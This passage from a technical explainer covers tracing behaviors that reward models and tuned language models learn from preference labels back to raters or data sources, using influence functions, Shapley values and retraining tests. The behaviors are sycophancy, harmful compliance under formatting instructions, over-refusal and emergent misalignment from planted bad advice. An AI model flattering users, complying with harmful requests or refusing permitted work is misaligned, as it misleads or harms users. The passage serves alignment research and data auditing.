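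Expert review helps most with questions of fact, such as whether the answer about cleaners is accurate and whether the information is already on the products' labels. Experts can't settle how much risk is acceptable, and their backgrounds also affect their judgments, as the study of gang-related tweets showed.

Written reasons can reveal the rule behind a choice. Chen and colleagues describe how two annotators may both notice that two sentences share many words, but only one takes this as proof that the second follows from the first. Their labels alone would show only that they disagreed. Raters may invent a reason after the fact, so the auditor should check whether the stated reason predicts their choices on new pairs.

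| Check | Suggests error | Suggests viewpoint | Suggests instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat labeling | The rater often reverses their choice | The rater keeps choosing the refusal | Same as for a viewpoint |
| Changed instructions | Choices vary with no clear link to the rules | The rater still prefers the refusal | The rater switches to the answer |
| Expert review | The rater missed or misunderstood a fact | Experts agree on the facts but differ about the risk | Experts who apply the old rules also choose the refusal |
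| Written reasons | The reason doesn't match the responses | The rater describes a risk that worries them | The rater cites a rule or an example from the guidelines |

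## Measuring which labels moved the reward model

Knowing what a rater favors doesn't show whether that rater's labels changed the reward model. Leave-one-out training tests a label's effect directly by training the reward model once with the label and once without it, then comparing how the two versions score flattering and blunt responses. Testing all 15,000 labels this way would take 15,000 extra training runs, and most of the differences would probably be smaller than those caused by shuffling the data. Influence functions estimate the same effect from one trained model.

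### From one label to an influence score

The idea is to change a label's weight slightly instead of removing it. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on label $i$ for a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ labels. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $L$. If label $i$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters satisfy

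$$\nabla L(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0$$

where the gradient $\nabla$ lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. It measures how steeply the average loss over all the data rises as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$ in each direction.

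An auditor cares about a behavior, not about parameters, so the last step is to choose a target $f(\theta)$ that measures the behavior. The chain rule then gives the influence score:

$$I_i = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means more weight on label $i$ would raise $f$. Removing the label corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I_i/n$.

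Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient for a preference pair is

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,\big[\nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)\big]$$

The first factor is the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice the rater did not make. If the model assigned 95% probability to the rater's choice, the factor is 0.05, and if it assigned 20%, the factor is 0.8. Labels that go against the rest of the data therefore tend to have more influence.

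The earlier example with one rater in five is simple enough to check. Suppose there are 1,000 labels on mixed pairs, 540 of them for agreement, and the model's only parameter is the score gap between agreeing and correcting responses. With the gap as the target, the formula predicts that removing one label for agreement lowers the gap by $1/540$, or 0.00185. Refitting the model gives the same answer to five decimal places. Removing a label for correction raises the gap by $1/460$, which is slightly more because those labels are rarer.

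Real reward models are much harder to analyze because the derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, and neural networks rarely reach one. Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature to make it invertible. According to *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026), the resulting score approximates how the trained model would respond to the new weights under a penalty for changing its outputs and parameters. That response can differ from what training from scratch would produce.

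The auditor has to choose the target before calculating scores. For sycophancy, it could be the mean reward gap on a set of mixed pairs, or the model's loss on pairs where the blunt response is the right choice. In either case, a positive score means the label pushes toward flattery. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the score for DPO and finds that it measures whether a training pair pulls the model in the same direction as the target pairs. It also notes that ordinary influence functions treat the target set as an oracle. If the blunt responses in that set are also short, labels that favor long responses will look sycophantic.

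### Finding biases that researchers had planted

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores can find biased preference labels. They ran two experiments, each with 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In the first, they planted a length bias by flipping 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response was marked as preferred. In the second, they planted a sycophancy bias. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5, then flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic response. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each dataset.

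The planted sycophancy was fairly mild, because the researchers flipped only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 1.5 points. The ratings were also rough. They correlated with human ratings at 0.56, and two human raters' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.62.

The researchers used separate pairs as targets. In 2,629 of them the preferred response was the shorter one, and in 171 it was the less sycophantic one. A label got a high score if giving it more weight would increase the reward model's loss on those pairs.

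Influence scores identified flipped labels with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, meaning that a randomly chosen flipped label scored higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% and 71% of the time. The best of four other scoring methods, which used the reward model's confidence or the distance between examples, reached 0.616 and 0.585. Influence scores also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same rate of false alarms.

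Much of the paper's technical contribution is making this computationally feasible. The researchers trained only about 42 million added parameters, but the Hessian for these would still have more than $10^{15}$ entries. An existing method, DataInf, replaces the inverse Hessian with a formula that needs only dot products between gradients. Min and colleagues then compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, randomly flipping their signs and summing them into 65,536 bins. This approximately preserves the dot products and barely changed the AUC.

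Compression reduced the storage for 100,000 labels from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Preparing the gradients took about 11 hours and calculating the scores took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf. An auditor could therefore test several behaviors quickly by reusing the stored gradients. The researchers could not compare their scores with exact ones, which would take too much computation for a model of this size, and they warn that the error may grow with larger models.

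The choice of target set mattered even more than the approximation. When the researchers looked for length bias using pairs in which the *longer* response was preferred, the AUC fell to 0.202, about as far below chance as the original result was above it. With a target set from HelpSteer2, whose prompts and responses are quite different, the AUC was 0.620. The target set didn't need to be large, as performance leveled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

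The researchers also flipped the highest-scoring labels and retrained the reward model. The table shows how often each version scored the preferred response higher in the sycophancy experiment.

| Training labels | Less sycophantic response preferred | More sycophantic response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Top 2.09% flipped | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Top 4.17% flipped | 62.0% | 69.3% |
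| Top 6.26% flipped | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original labels, no planted bias | 62.6% | 74.0% |

Flipping the 6.26% of labels with the highest scores made the reward model favor less sycophantic responses more strongly than it did with the original labels. This is good evidence that the high-scoring labels were moving the reward model, but much weaker evidence that those labels were wrong, because flipping labels that favor sycophancy should have this effect whether or not the raters made mistakes. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same 171 pairs they had used to pick the labels, and report no comparison with random flips.

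### Flagged labels in the original data

Planted biases follow a simple rule, so Min and colleagues also scored the original HH-RLHF labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, chose between the responses for the 100 highest-scoring labels and 100 random ones without seeing the original choices. A label counted as wrong if they preferred the other response.

| Target | Labels judged | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
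|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length | Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy | Top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy | Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The scores clearly found labels that other people dispute. The contrast is smaller for sycophancy, with 55 wrong labels against 33, but it is still unlikely to be due to chance. The 100 flagged labels are the most extreme 0.7% of the data, so the scores would probably do worse further down the list.

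The judges chose the more helpful and honest response and did not say whether flattery had swayed the original rater. In one of the flagged pairs, a user tells the assistant it was right that Wells Fargo is older than Bank of America. The original rater preferred the response in which the assistant effusively thanked the user for checking over the one in which it just said it was glad to have cleared up the question. Someone could reasonably prefer either, so a "wrong" label here may reflect the rater's viewpoint.

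Neither experiment traced a bias to a rater. In the first, the researchers planted the biases themselves, using a rule. In the second, they could not tell who had supplied the flagged labels because the public version of HH-RLHF has no rater IDs.

A smaller study found less benefit from removing flagged labels. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used a one-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% of labels with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The study also tested a simpler score that leaves out the Hessian. The two scores largely agreed on which labels were most harmful, but agreed little better than chance on which were most helpful. An auditor should therefore check whether a suspect label is still flagged under a different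 approximation.

### Why one flag proves little and many might not

If few labels are biased, even a useful detector is usually wrong about the labels it flags. Suppose 4.17% of 15,000 labels are biased, and the detector flags half of these and 20% of the unbiased labels. These rates are roughly what an AUC of 0.711 would imply if the scores followed bell curves. The detector would flag about 313 biased labels and 2,875 unbiased ones, so about one in ten flagged labels would be biased.

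A lower threshold catches more biased labels but makes each flag less reliable. To catch 80% of the flipped labels in the sycophancy experiment, Min and colleagues would have had to flag 51% of the unflipped ones, and only about 6% of the flags would have been right. Blaming a rater for one flagged label would therefore usually be a mistake.

Many labels from the same rater can provide much better evidence. Suppose a rater gave 200 labels, of which 30% are biased. With the original threshold, the detector would flag

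$$0.3 \times 50\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 29\%$$

of them, or 58 labels. For an unbiased rater, it would flag 20%, or 40 labels. The standard error for 200 labels is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/200}$, or 2.8 percentage points, so the difference is about three standard errors. That would be substantial evidence about the rater, although nearly half of the 58 flags would still be wrong.

The calculation assumes that a false alarm on one of a rater's labels doesn't make false alarms on their other labels more likely. This may well be wrong, because similar pairs have similar gradients, so a rater who receives a batch of emotional conversations could get many false alarms at once. The temporary shifts that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize would also make biased labels come in runs. If flags on the same rater's labels had a correlation of just 0.02, the standard error would rise to 6.3 points and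 the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

The calculation also assumes that all unbiased raters have the same false-alarm rate. If the detector flags 29% of unbiased labels on emotional topics, an unbiased rater who works only on those topics will look like the biased rater. As with raw choices, the auditor should compare raters within each topic.

Testing many raters at once also makes it more likely that an unbiased rater will stand out by chance. In a pool of 200 unbiased raters with independent flags, at least one would get 58 or more flags about a quarter of the time. As with the earlier flattery estimates, the auditor should use a fresh set of labels to check anyone who stands out.

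### Adding up scores by rater

Turning scores into flags loses information, because a label just over the threshold counts as much as one far above it. An auditor who has rater IDs can instead add up each rater's scores. The total estimates how much the rater's labels together moved the target, and the average estimates how much a typical label moved it.

Total and average scores can rank raters differently. Suppose one rater gave 2,000 labels with an average score of 0.002, and another gave 100 labels with an average of 0.03. Their totals are 4 and 3, so the first rater had more effect on the reward model, even though the second rater's labels pushed toward flattery 15 times as hard on average. A developer who wants to change the reward model should look at the total. Someone asking whether a rater labels unusually should start with the average, then check whether the rater received more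 mixed pairs than others.

A total near zero could come from many weak contributions or from strong ones that cancel, as Choi and colleagues point out. For example, a rater's labels might push the model toward flattery in creative work and away from it on factual questions. Removing those labels could then change the model's behavior on both kinds of prompt without changing the average. The auditor should therefore report how much a rater's scores vary and calculate separate totals for the main types of prompt.

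The pattern of a rater's scores may even reveal what the rater values. In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated two labelers who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. "Alice", an expert, labeled 432 pairs, and "Bob" labeled 8,218. The researchers used Alice's pairs as the target, divided Bob's labels into a more helpful and a less helpful half, and fitted new weights for Bob that best separated the halves. Agreement between the two labelers' choices rose by 15.8% from about 73%. But Bob supplied all the training labels, so the experiment didn't test whether his influence could be separated from that of other raters.

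### Whether the total predicts the effect of removing a rater

Influence functions assume a tiny change to the data, but removing all of a prolific rater's labels is a large one. In the example with 1,000 labels, the fifth of raters who like agreement gave 180 labels for agreement and 20 for correction. Adding up the scores predicts that removing these labels would lower the gap by $180/540 - 20/460 = 0.29$. The actual drop is 0.36, from +0.16 to −0.20. The predicted drop is too small because each score is calculated as if all the other labels stay, but each remaining label for agreement matters more as others are removed.

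The error is small for a rater with few labels. For a rater who gave 10 of the 1,000 labels, nine of them for agreement, the total is within about 1% of the true effect.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on real datasets, such as hospital records and spam emails. They retrained models after removing groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, one group at a time. The totals ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect. The researchers also constructed cases in which the total had the wrong sign.

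One of Koh and colleagues' tests is unusually close to tracing behavior to individual raters, because it grouped examples by the person who wrote them. In MultiNLI, a language-understanding dataset, 380 crowdworkers wrote 392,702 examples. Koh and colleagues calculated the total predicted effect of each worker's examples, then retrained the model without them. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

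The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. Workers who improved the model on fiction and face-to-face conversation tended to make it worse on travel and government texts, or the reverse, so a worker's influence depended heavily on the genre being tested. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the most prolific worker, who wrote 35,000 examples. According to the main text, removing these examples made the model worse overall, but according to the appendix, the examples lowered performance on many genres. Sign errors are easy to make with influence scores, and a sign error in a trace would lead us to blame a rater for a behavior that their labels reduced.

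All of these results come from logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. The MultiNLI model picked the right answer out of three only 50.4% of the time, and the MultiNLI workers wrote sentences instead of comparing responses.

Newer tests on neural networks are less encouraging. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) deliberately grouped similar examples, a hard case for methods that simply add up individual influence scores. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between these totals and the results of retraining ranged from strong to near zero. A rater with consistent habits may produce a similar group of labels.

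*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes two ways that adding up individual influence scores can mispredict the effect of removing a group of examples. In amplification, removing the group has a much larger effect than the total suggests. This can happen, for example, when the group contains several copies of one example, because removing a single copy has little effect while the others remain. In cancellation, removing more examples undoes part of the effect of removing the first ones.

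Heo and colleagues correct for some of this by adding a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when both change the target in similar ways. The correction improved the rank correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67. It also improved the selection of training examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The model averaged 66.9 on seven tasks when trained on examples chosen by the corrected scores, 63.0 with random examples, and 57.3 with examples chosen by ordinary influence scores. Nobody appears to have tested the correction on preference labels grouped by rater.

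An auditor could also skip the individual scores. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) calculates influence directly for groups and reports similar accuracy with less computation in small and medium-sized experiments. This would suit an auditor who needs only one number per rater, but it would hide any variation among that rater's labels.

### Training without one rater at a time

Leave-one-rater-out training avoids these approximations. The auditor trains the reward model on all the labels, trains it again without one rater's labels, and compares the target between the two models. Doing this for all 227 raters in MultiPref would take 228 training runs. If roughly 20 people supplied most of the labels, as in Anthropic's early workforce, about 21 runs would cover them.

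The actual number of runs needed is higher because training is partly random. Suppose the reward gap varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing one rater's labels changes the gap by 0.01. The auditor would need about 32 runs with the rater and 32 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. Doing the same for every rater in MultiPref would take about 7,300 runs. The auditor could reduce that number by using influence totals to shortlist raters and retraining only for those.

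*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) gives a small example from computer vision, where annotators draw boxes around objects in images. The researchers divided the annotators into four groups and trained four models, each without one group's annotations. The model trained without the largest group, which had supplied 38% of the annotations, performed best. The researchers concluded that including less precise annotators can make a model worse. However, each group had annotated different images, so differences between the images could also explain the result.

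Leaving out one rater at a time can miss raters who duplicate each other's effect. Suppose a reward model's gap in favor of flattery is 0 without raters A and B, 0.4 with only one of them, and 0.5 with both. Removing either rater alone lowers the gap by only 0.1, although together they account for all of it.

### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, divide the whole effect among the contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the target after training on the labels of a set of raters $S$. With $n$ raters, the Shapley value of rater $i$ is

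$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change from adding rater $i$ to the raters in $S$. The weights make the sum equal to the average of this change over every order in which the raters could join. In the example, A adds 0.4 when joining first and 0.1 when joining second, so A's value is 0.25. B's value is also 0.25, and the two add up to 0.5.

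Ghorbani and Zou (2019) argue in *What is your data worth?* that a fair valuation of data should meet three conditions. A source that never changes the result gets zero, two sources that always make the same difference get equal values, and a source's value for the sum of two targets is the sum of its values for each. Shapley values are the only values that meet all three conditions and also add up to the whole effect. Leave-one-out scores meet the three conditions too, but in the example they add up to 0.2 instead of 0.5.

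One of their applications also shows how a negative value can mislead. They valued data from 22 British health centers for predicting cancer, and the Nottingham center got a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in the Nottingham data, patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. The center may simply have had unusual patients. A rater with an unusual set of prompts could get a negative value in the same way.

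The main obstacle is the number of training runs. An exact calculation needs a separate model for every combination of raters, which means $2^n - 1$ runs for $n$ raters, or more than a million for 20. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders, add data sources one at a time, and stop when further sources barely change the result. With 20 raters and 100 random orders, this would take up to 2,000 runs. Jia, Dao and colleagues propose other approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019).

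Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce the number of training runs needed to compute Shapley values for $n$ data sources from $2^n - 1$ to $n$ for methods such as DPO. They tune the model on each source separately, record how much this changes the log-probability of each response, and add up the changes to estimate the result for any combination of sources. With nine sources of preference data, they needed nine runs instead of 511. The estimates differed from models tuned on the combinations by no more than twice the normal variation between training runs. One possible use they list is deciding which sources are responsible for undesirable behavior.

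But the method estimates what would happen if developers tuned on one source after another, and they usually pool all raters' labels. In the example with one rater in five, DPO on the pooled labels would learn a gap of +0.16. In the method's idealized theory, that fifth of the raters contributes +2.20 and the others contribute −0.20, for a total of +2.00. A group has its full effect in this theory however few labels it supplied, so the method could greatly exaggerate a small group's influence. The nine sources were whole datasets, and a model tuned on one rater's few hundred labels would probably be much less reliable.

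Even an exact Shapley value for the reward model would not show whether the rater's labels changed the policy. Finding that out requires retraining the policy as well. Methods that trace behavior with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, also require this retraining.

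## Testing the trace by retraining and ruling out other sources

The most direct way to test whether particular labels changed the tuned model is to remove or reverse them, tune the model again from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and see whether the behavior changes. Researchers have run this test on sets of preference pairs and on the models that wrote the responses, with mixed results. Nobody appears to have run it on the labels of individual raters.

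### Why a removal needs a control

Removing any preference data can weaken a learned behavior, because a model trained on less data tends to change less from its starting point. Retraining after removing the same amount of data at random controls for this.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee (2026) report an experiment that shows why a retraining test needs a control in which the same number of examples is removed at random. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on narrow bad advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and 18.7% of this model's answers to such questions were misaligned. When they removed half of the examples at random and retrained, the rate fell to 13.9%, although the proportion of bad advice had barely changed. Without this control,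 an auditor who removed 6,000 suspected examples and saw the same drop could have mistaken it for proof that those examples caused the misalignment.

They also used several methods to pick the 6,000 examples most likely to be responsible.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Bad examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence scores | 4,249 | 12.2% |
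| Similarity of changes in the model's activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

Influence scores found more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing those examples helped much less. An auditor who only counted how many bad examples each method caught would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

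A behavior can also disappear because the retraining went badly. In a later test, removing the examples picked by a probe seemed to stop a model from mentioning ethical frameworks. Rosser and Lee then found that its scores on all the other behaviors also resembled those of the model before fine-tuning, so it had apparently learned very little. An auditor should therefore also check unrelated abilities.

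Reversing labels is a stronger intervention than removing them. In the earlier example with 540 labels for agreement and 460 for correction, the score gap is 0.16. Removing 100 agreement labels lowers the gap to −0.04, while reversing them lowers it to −0.24. Reversal overstates what the labels contributed, because it also adds 100 new labels for correction, but it is useful for detecting effects too small to show up after removal.

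### Removing pairs that taught harmful compliance

The clearest success on real preference data comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Xiao and Aranguri studied a behavior that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 learned during DPO. The tuned model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request also limited the message to 50 words. Before DPO, the model had refused both requests.

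To find the responsible pairs, they collected 150 harmful requests on which the two checkpoints differed in this way. They fed both checkpoints' responses through the model as it was before DPO, recorded its internal activations, and subtracted one set from the other. The average difference, $v$, is a direction in the model's activations that represents the new habit. Each training pair then got a score

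$$s_i = \cos\big(v,\; a(x_i, y_w) - a(x_i, y_l)\big)$$

where $a$ is the model's average activation on a response and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. A high score means that the preferred response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's behavior changed. As a check, the researchers added $v$ to the activations of the earlier checkpoint, and it began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but not with the same requests on their own.

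They then removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000, about 8%, and repeated DPO. On 120 prompts taken from real conversations, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63% compared with training on all the data. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced the rate by 78%, with a small loss in math performance. The researchers also removed random pairs as a control, and tried ranking pairs by gradients and by a language model's judgments. The probe's ranking worked best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternative rankings did better for the smallest removal.

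Both interventions slightly increased over-refusal. The dataset seems to have pushed the model toward both compliance and refusal. In one of the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected one is a refusal. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. An auditor could probably use the same method to look for labels that teach over-refusal, but Xiao and Aranguri did not test this.

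Movva and colleagues altered human votes but measured the effect only on a reward model. They reversed up to 1,000 labels on the Chatbot Arena pairs described earlier, in which voters had mostly chosen unsafe content over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right response in 8.9% of safety comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 labels raised this to 46.2% without significantly changing performance in other areas.

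This is good evidence that a small set of votes can strongly affect a reward model. It doesn't show whether a tuned policy would have become safer, or whether the votes came from a few prolific users or from a thousand different people. One could partly answer the second question by looking for similar votes in the Chatbot Arena release that includes user IDs.

### Removing whole sources

Xiao and Aranguri also ran the test that comes closest to removing raters. Twenty language models had written the responses in the Olmo 2 preference data. For each model, they calculated what share of its winning responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares, which reduced the harmful behavior by 84%.

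An auditor with rater IDs would work in much the same way, adding up the scores for each rater and removing everything the worst raters supplied, including pairs that look harmless. But the sources in this dataset wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded all of them, so the dataset in effect had a single rater. Dropping a rater removes that person's labels and can leave other raters' labels on the same pairs, whereas dropping a response generator removes some of the responses being compared.

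If the 20 models appeared equally often, dropping four of them would remove about 37% of all pairs, so the loss of data could account for part of the 84% reduction. Dropping four randomly chosen models would be a fair comparison.

The researchers ranked the models in four ways and got a different set of four each time. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with each of the 150 requests rather than with their average. Which set is right may not matter much to a developer who wants a safer model. If the sources had been people, however, the researchers would have had four different groups of suspects, each produced by a reasonable method. Even if removing one group's data had worked, that would not show that everyone in the group had contributed.

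### When targeted filtering does no better than chance

After their experiment with planted financial advice, Rosser and Lee tried the same methods on ordinary training data, but the methods mostly failed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 example responses and picked seven behaviors that the model showed more often afterwards, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible, then retrained the model.

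For every behavior except refusal, these removals generally did no better than random ones. Most surprisingly, removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model validate feelings any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns together with the word "valid". Removing all the bold formatting from the training examples also did not reduce how often the model used bold.

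Rosser and Lee then trained the model only on coding problems. Most of the behaviors appeared anyway, including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides, though the model used bold text and validated feelings less often. Refusal did not increase, but the model started refusing when the researchers added back the examples that their methods had linked to refusal. Adding examples back shows that they can produce the behavior, while removing them shows only that the model does less of it without them.

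They favor the explanation that the model had already learned how an assistant talks from earlier training, which included reasoning traces and instruction-following data. Almost any fine-tuning on assistant responses could then bring out all the habits together. They also consider it possible that each example teaches a little of every habit. In either case, there would be no small set of responsible examples for an auditor to find.

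The study was quick and small, using 1% of the original data and adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The resulting model gave a usable assistant-like answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3. With 100 test questions per behavior, the researchers could also have missed modest effects.

The data consisted of example responses to imitate, with no preferences between responses, so the study provides no direct evidence about raters. But it is a reason not to assume that a model validates people's feelings because some rater liked that, since the model could already have had the habit before anyone compared two responses.

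### Sycophancy from the response generators

Blank and colleagues applied Xiao and Aranguri's method to the sycophancy that Olmo 3 acquires during DPO. Removing up to 60,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs had little effect. But as described earlier, reversing the rule-based labels cut sycophantic agreement from 35% to 0.6%, so the labels clearly mattered.

The two results are compatible if the cause is spread thinly across the data. In further tests with randomly chosen pairs, about 75,000 were enough to make the model as sycophantic as the full dataset did. Discarding about 70% of the data at random could therefore fail to reduce the sycophancy. In a case like this, the removed data may still have contributed to the behavior even if removing it changes nothing, because the remaining pairs are enough to produce the same behavior.

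Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the responses. In the rule-labeled pairs, one model, $C$, wrote every preferred response and another, $R$, wrote every rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

which is high for any response that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. Training on these labels rewards every habit in which the two models differ, whether or not it makes responses better. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and $\ln 22.5$ is about 3.1. Reversing the labels changes the sign.

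To test this explanation, the researchers used nine models to generate new responses to the same prompts, then trained models on responses from 15 pairings of these generators. The log-ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in how sycophantic the trained models became. Larger generators tended to be more sycophantic, so some of the correlation could come from other things that change with size.

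A second model family gave similar results. The original preference tuning of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but had the same large and small models write the responses, sycophancy more than doubled during tuning. Training the model to imitate only the preferred responses had less than half the effect of DPO, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

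No person labeled these pairs, but human raters could pass on sycophancy in the same way. A careful rater who usually picks the larger model's response because it is more accurate would produce almost the same labels as the rule. In the Olmo 3 data, when exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. In most pools, a rater with this record would be among the least likely to prefer sycophantic responses, but their labels could still make a model more sycophantic.

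To rule this out, an auditor needs to know which model wrote each response. The random-slopes model can then include the generators:

$$\Pr(\text{rater } i \text{ chooses the first response}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_i f + \gamma x + u_g - u_h)$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are the models that generated the first and second responses, and $u$ measures how much raters favor each model's responses in general. Including $u$ separates a preference for one generator's responses from a preference for flattery, but it doesn't stop the tuned model from picking up the generators' habits. To prevent that, the developer could make sure that each generator's responses win about equally often, or use generators with similar rates of sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues suggest.

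### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from raters' labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two open model families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers used each reward model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

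Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce these words, even before instruction tuning.

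Developers had trained the ten models on different data, so the researchers also trained their own. They trained a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same preference pairs in the same way. On one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. On another, the two became close only after roughly 100,000 pairs. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also large between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

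One-word answers are a narrow test, and the study did not measure sycophancy or refusal. But it does show that two developers could buy identical labels from the same raters and end up with reward models whose scores favor different values.

A retraining test controls for the base model because every version starts from the same one, but it only measures what the labels add. Olmo 3 already gave in to 12% of challenges before DPO, so no rater of its preference pairs could be responsible for that part of the final 32%. Preference tuning slightly lowered sycophancy in Tülu 3, so there would be no increase to trace. It is worth measuring the behavior at each stage of training before looking for raters. Repeating the retraining on a second base model would show whether the labels have a similar effect on it.

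### Labels and rubrics from AI models

If a developer combines human labels with AI feedback, a behavior may come from the AI judge. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the models should behave, into a rubric with 329 items. They had three open models rank candidate responses according to the constitution and score them on the relevant items. They then used regression to estimate how much each item contributed to each model's rankings.

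The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings rewarded it. The weight on sycophancy was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. All three judges had the same written principles, so something else must have caused their preferences to differ. An auditor should treat each AI judge as a separate rater, with its own ID and estimated tendency. Unlike a person, an AI judge can label the same pairs again at little cost.

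The researchers also increased the weight penalizing sycophancy and fine-tuned each model on the responses that then scored highest. After this training, the model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The researchers found this effect in all three models, and also for a type of text they had left out of training.

In another experiment, they tracked a known bias from preference labels to a tuned model. The task was to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. They changed some labels to favor the stereotypical recommendation, raising the probability of a change in steps. They trained a reward model on each version of the labels and used it to choose responses for fine-tuning. With ordinary reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotypical recommendations from the tuned model, even for movies, which were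 not part of the training. With rubric-based reward models, the recommendations changed little.

Raising the bias in steps gives stronger evidence than a single removal, because a steady increase in the behavior is hard to explain by chance. An auditor could test a suspected group of raters in a similar way by training with their labels at zero, half, full and double weight. In this study, however, the researchers had planted the bias themselves and fine-tuned on selected responses instead of using reinforcement learning.

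### Is refusal easier to trace than sycophancy?

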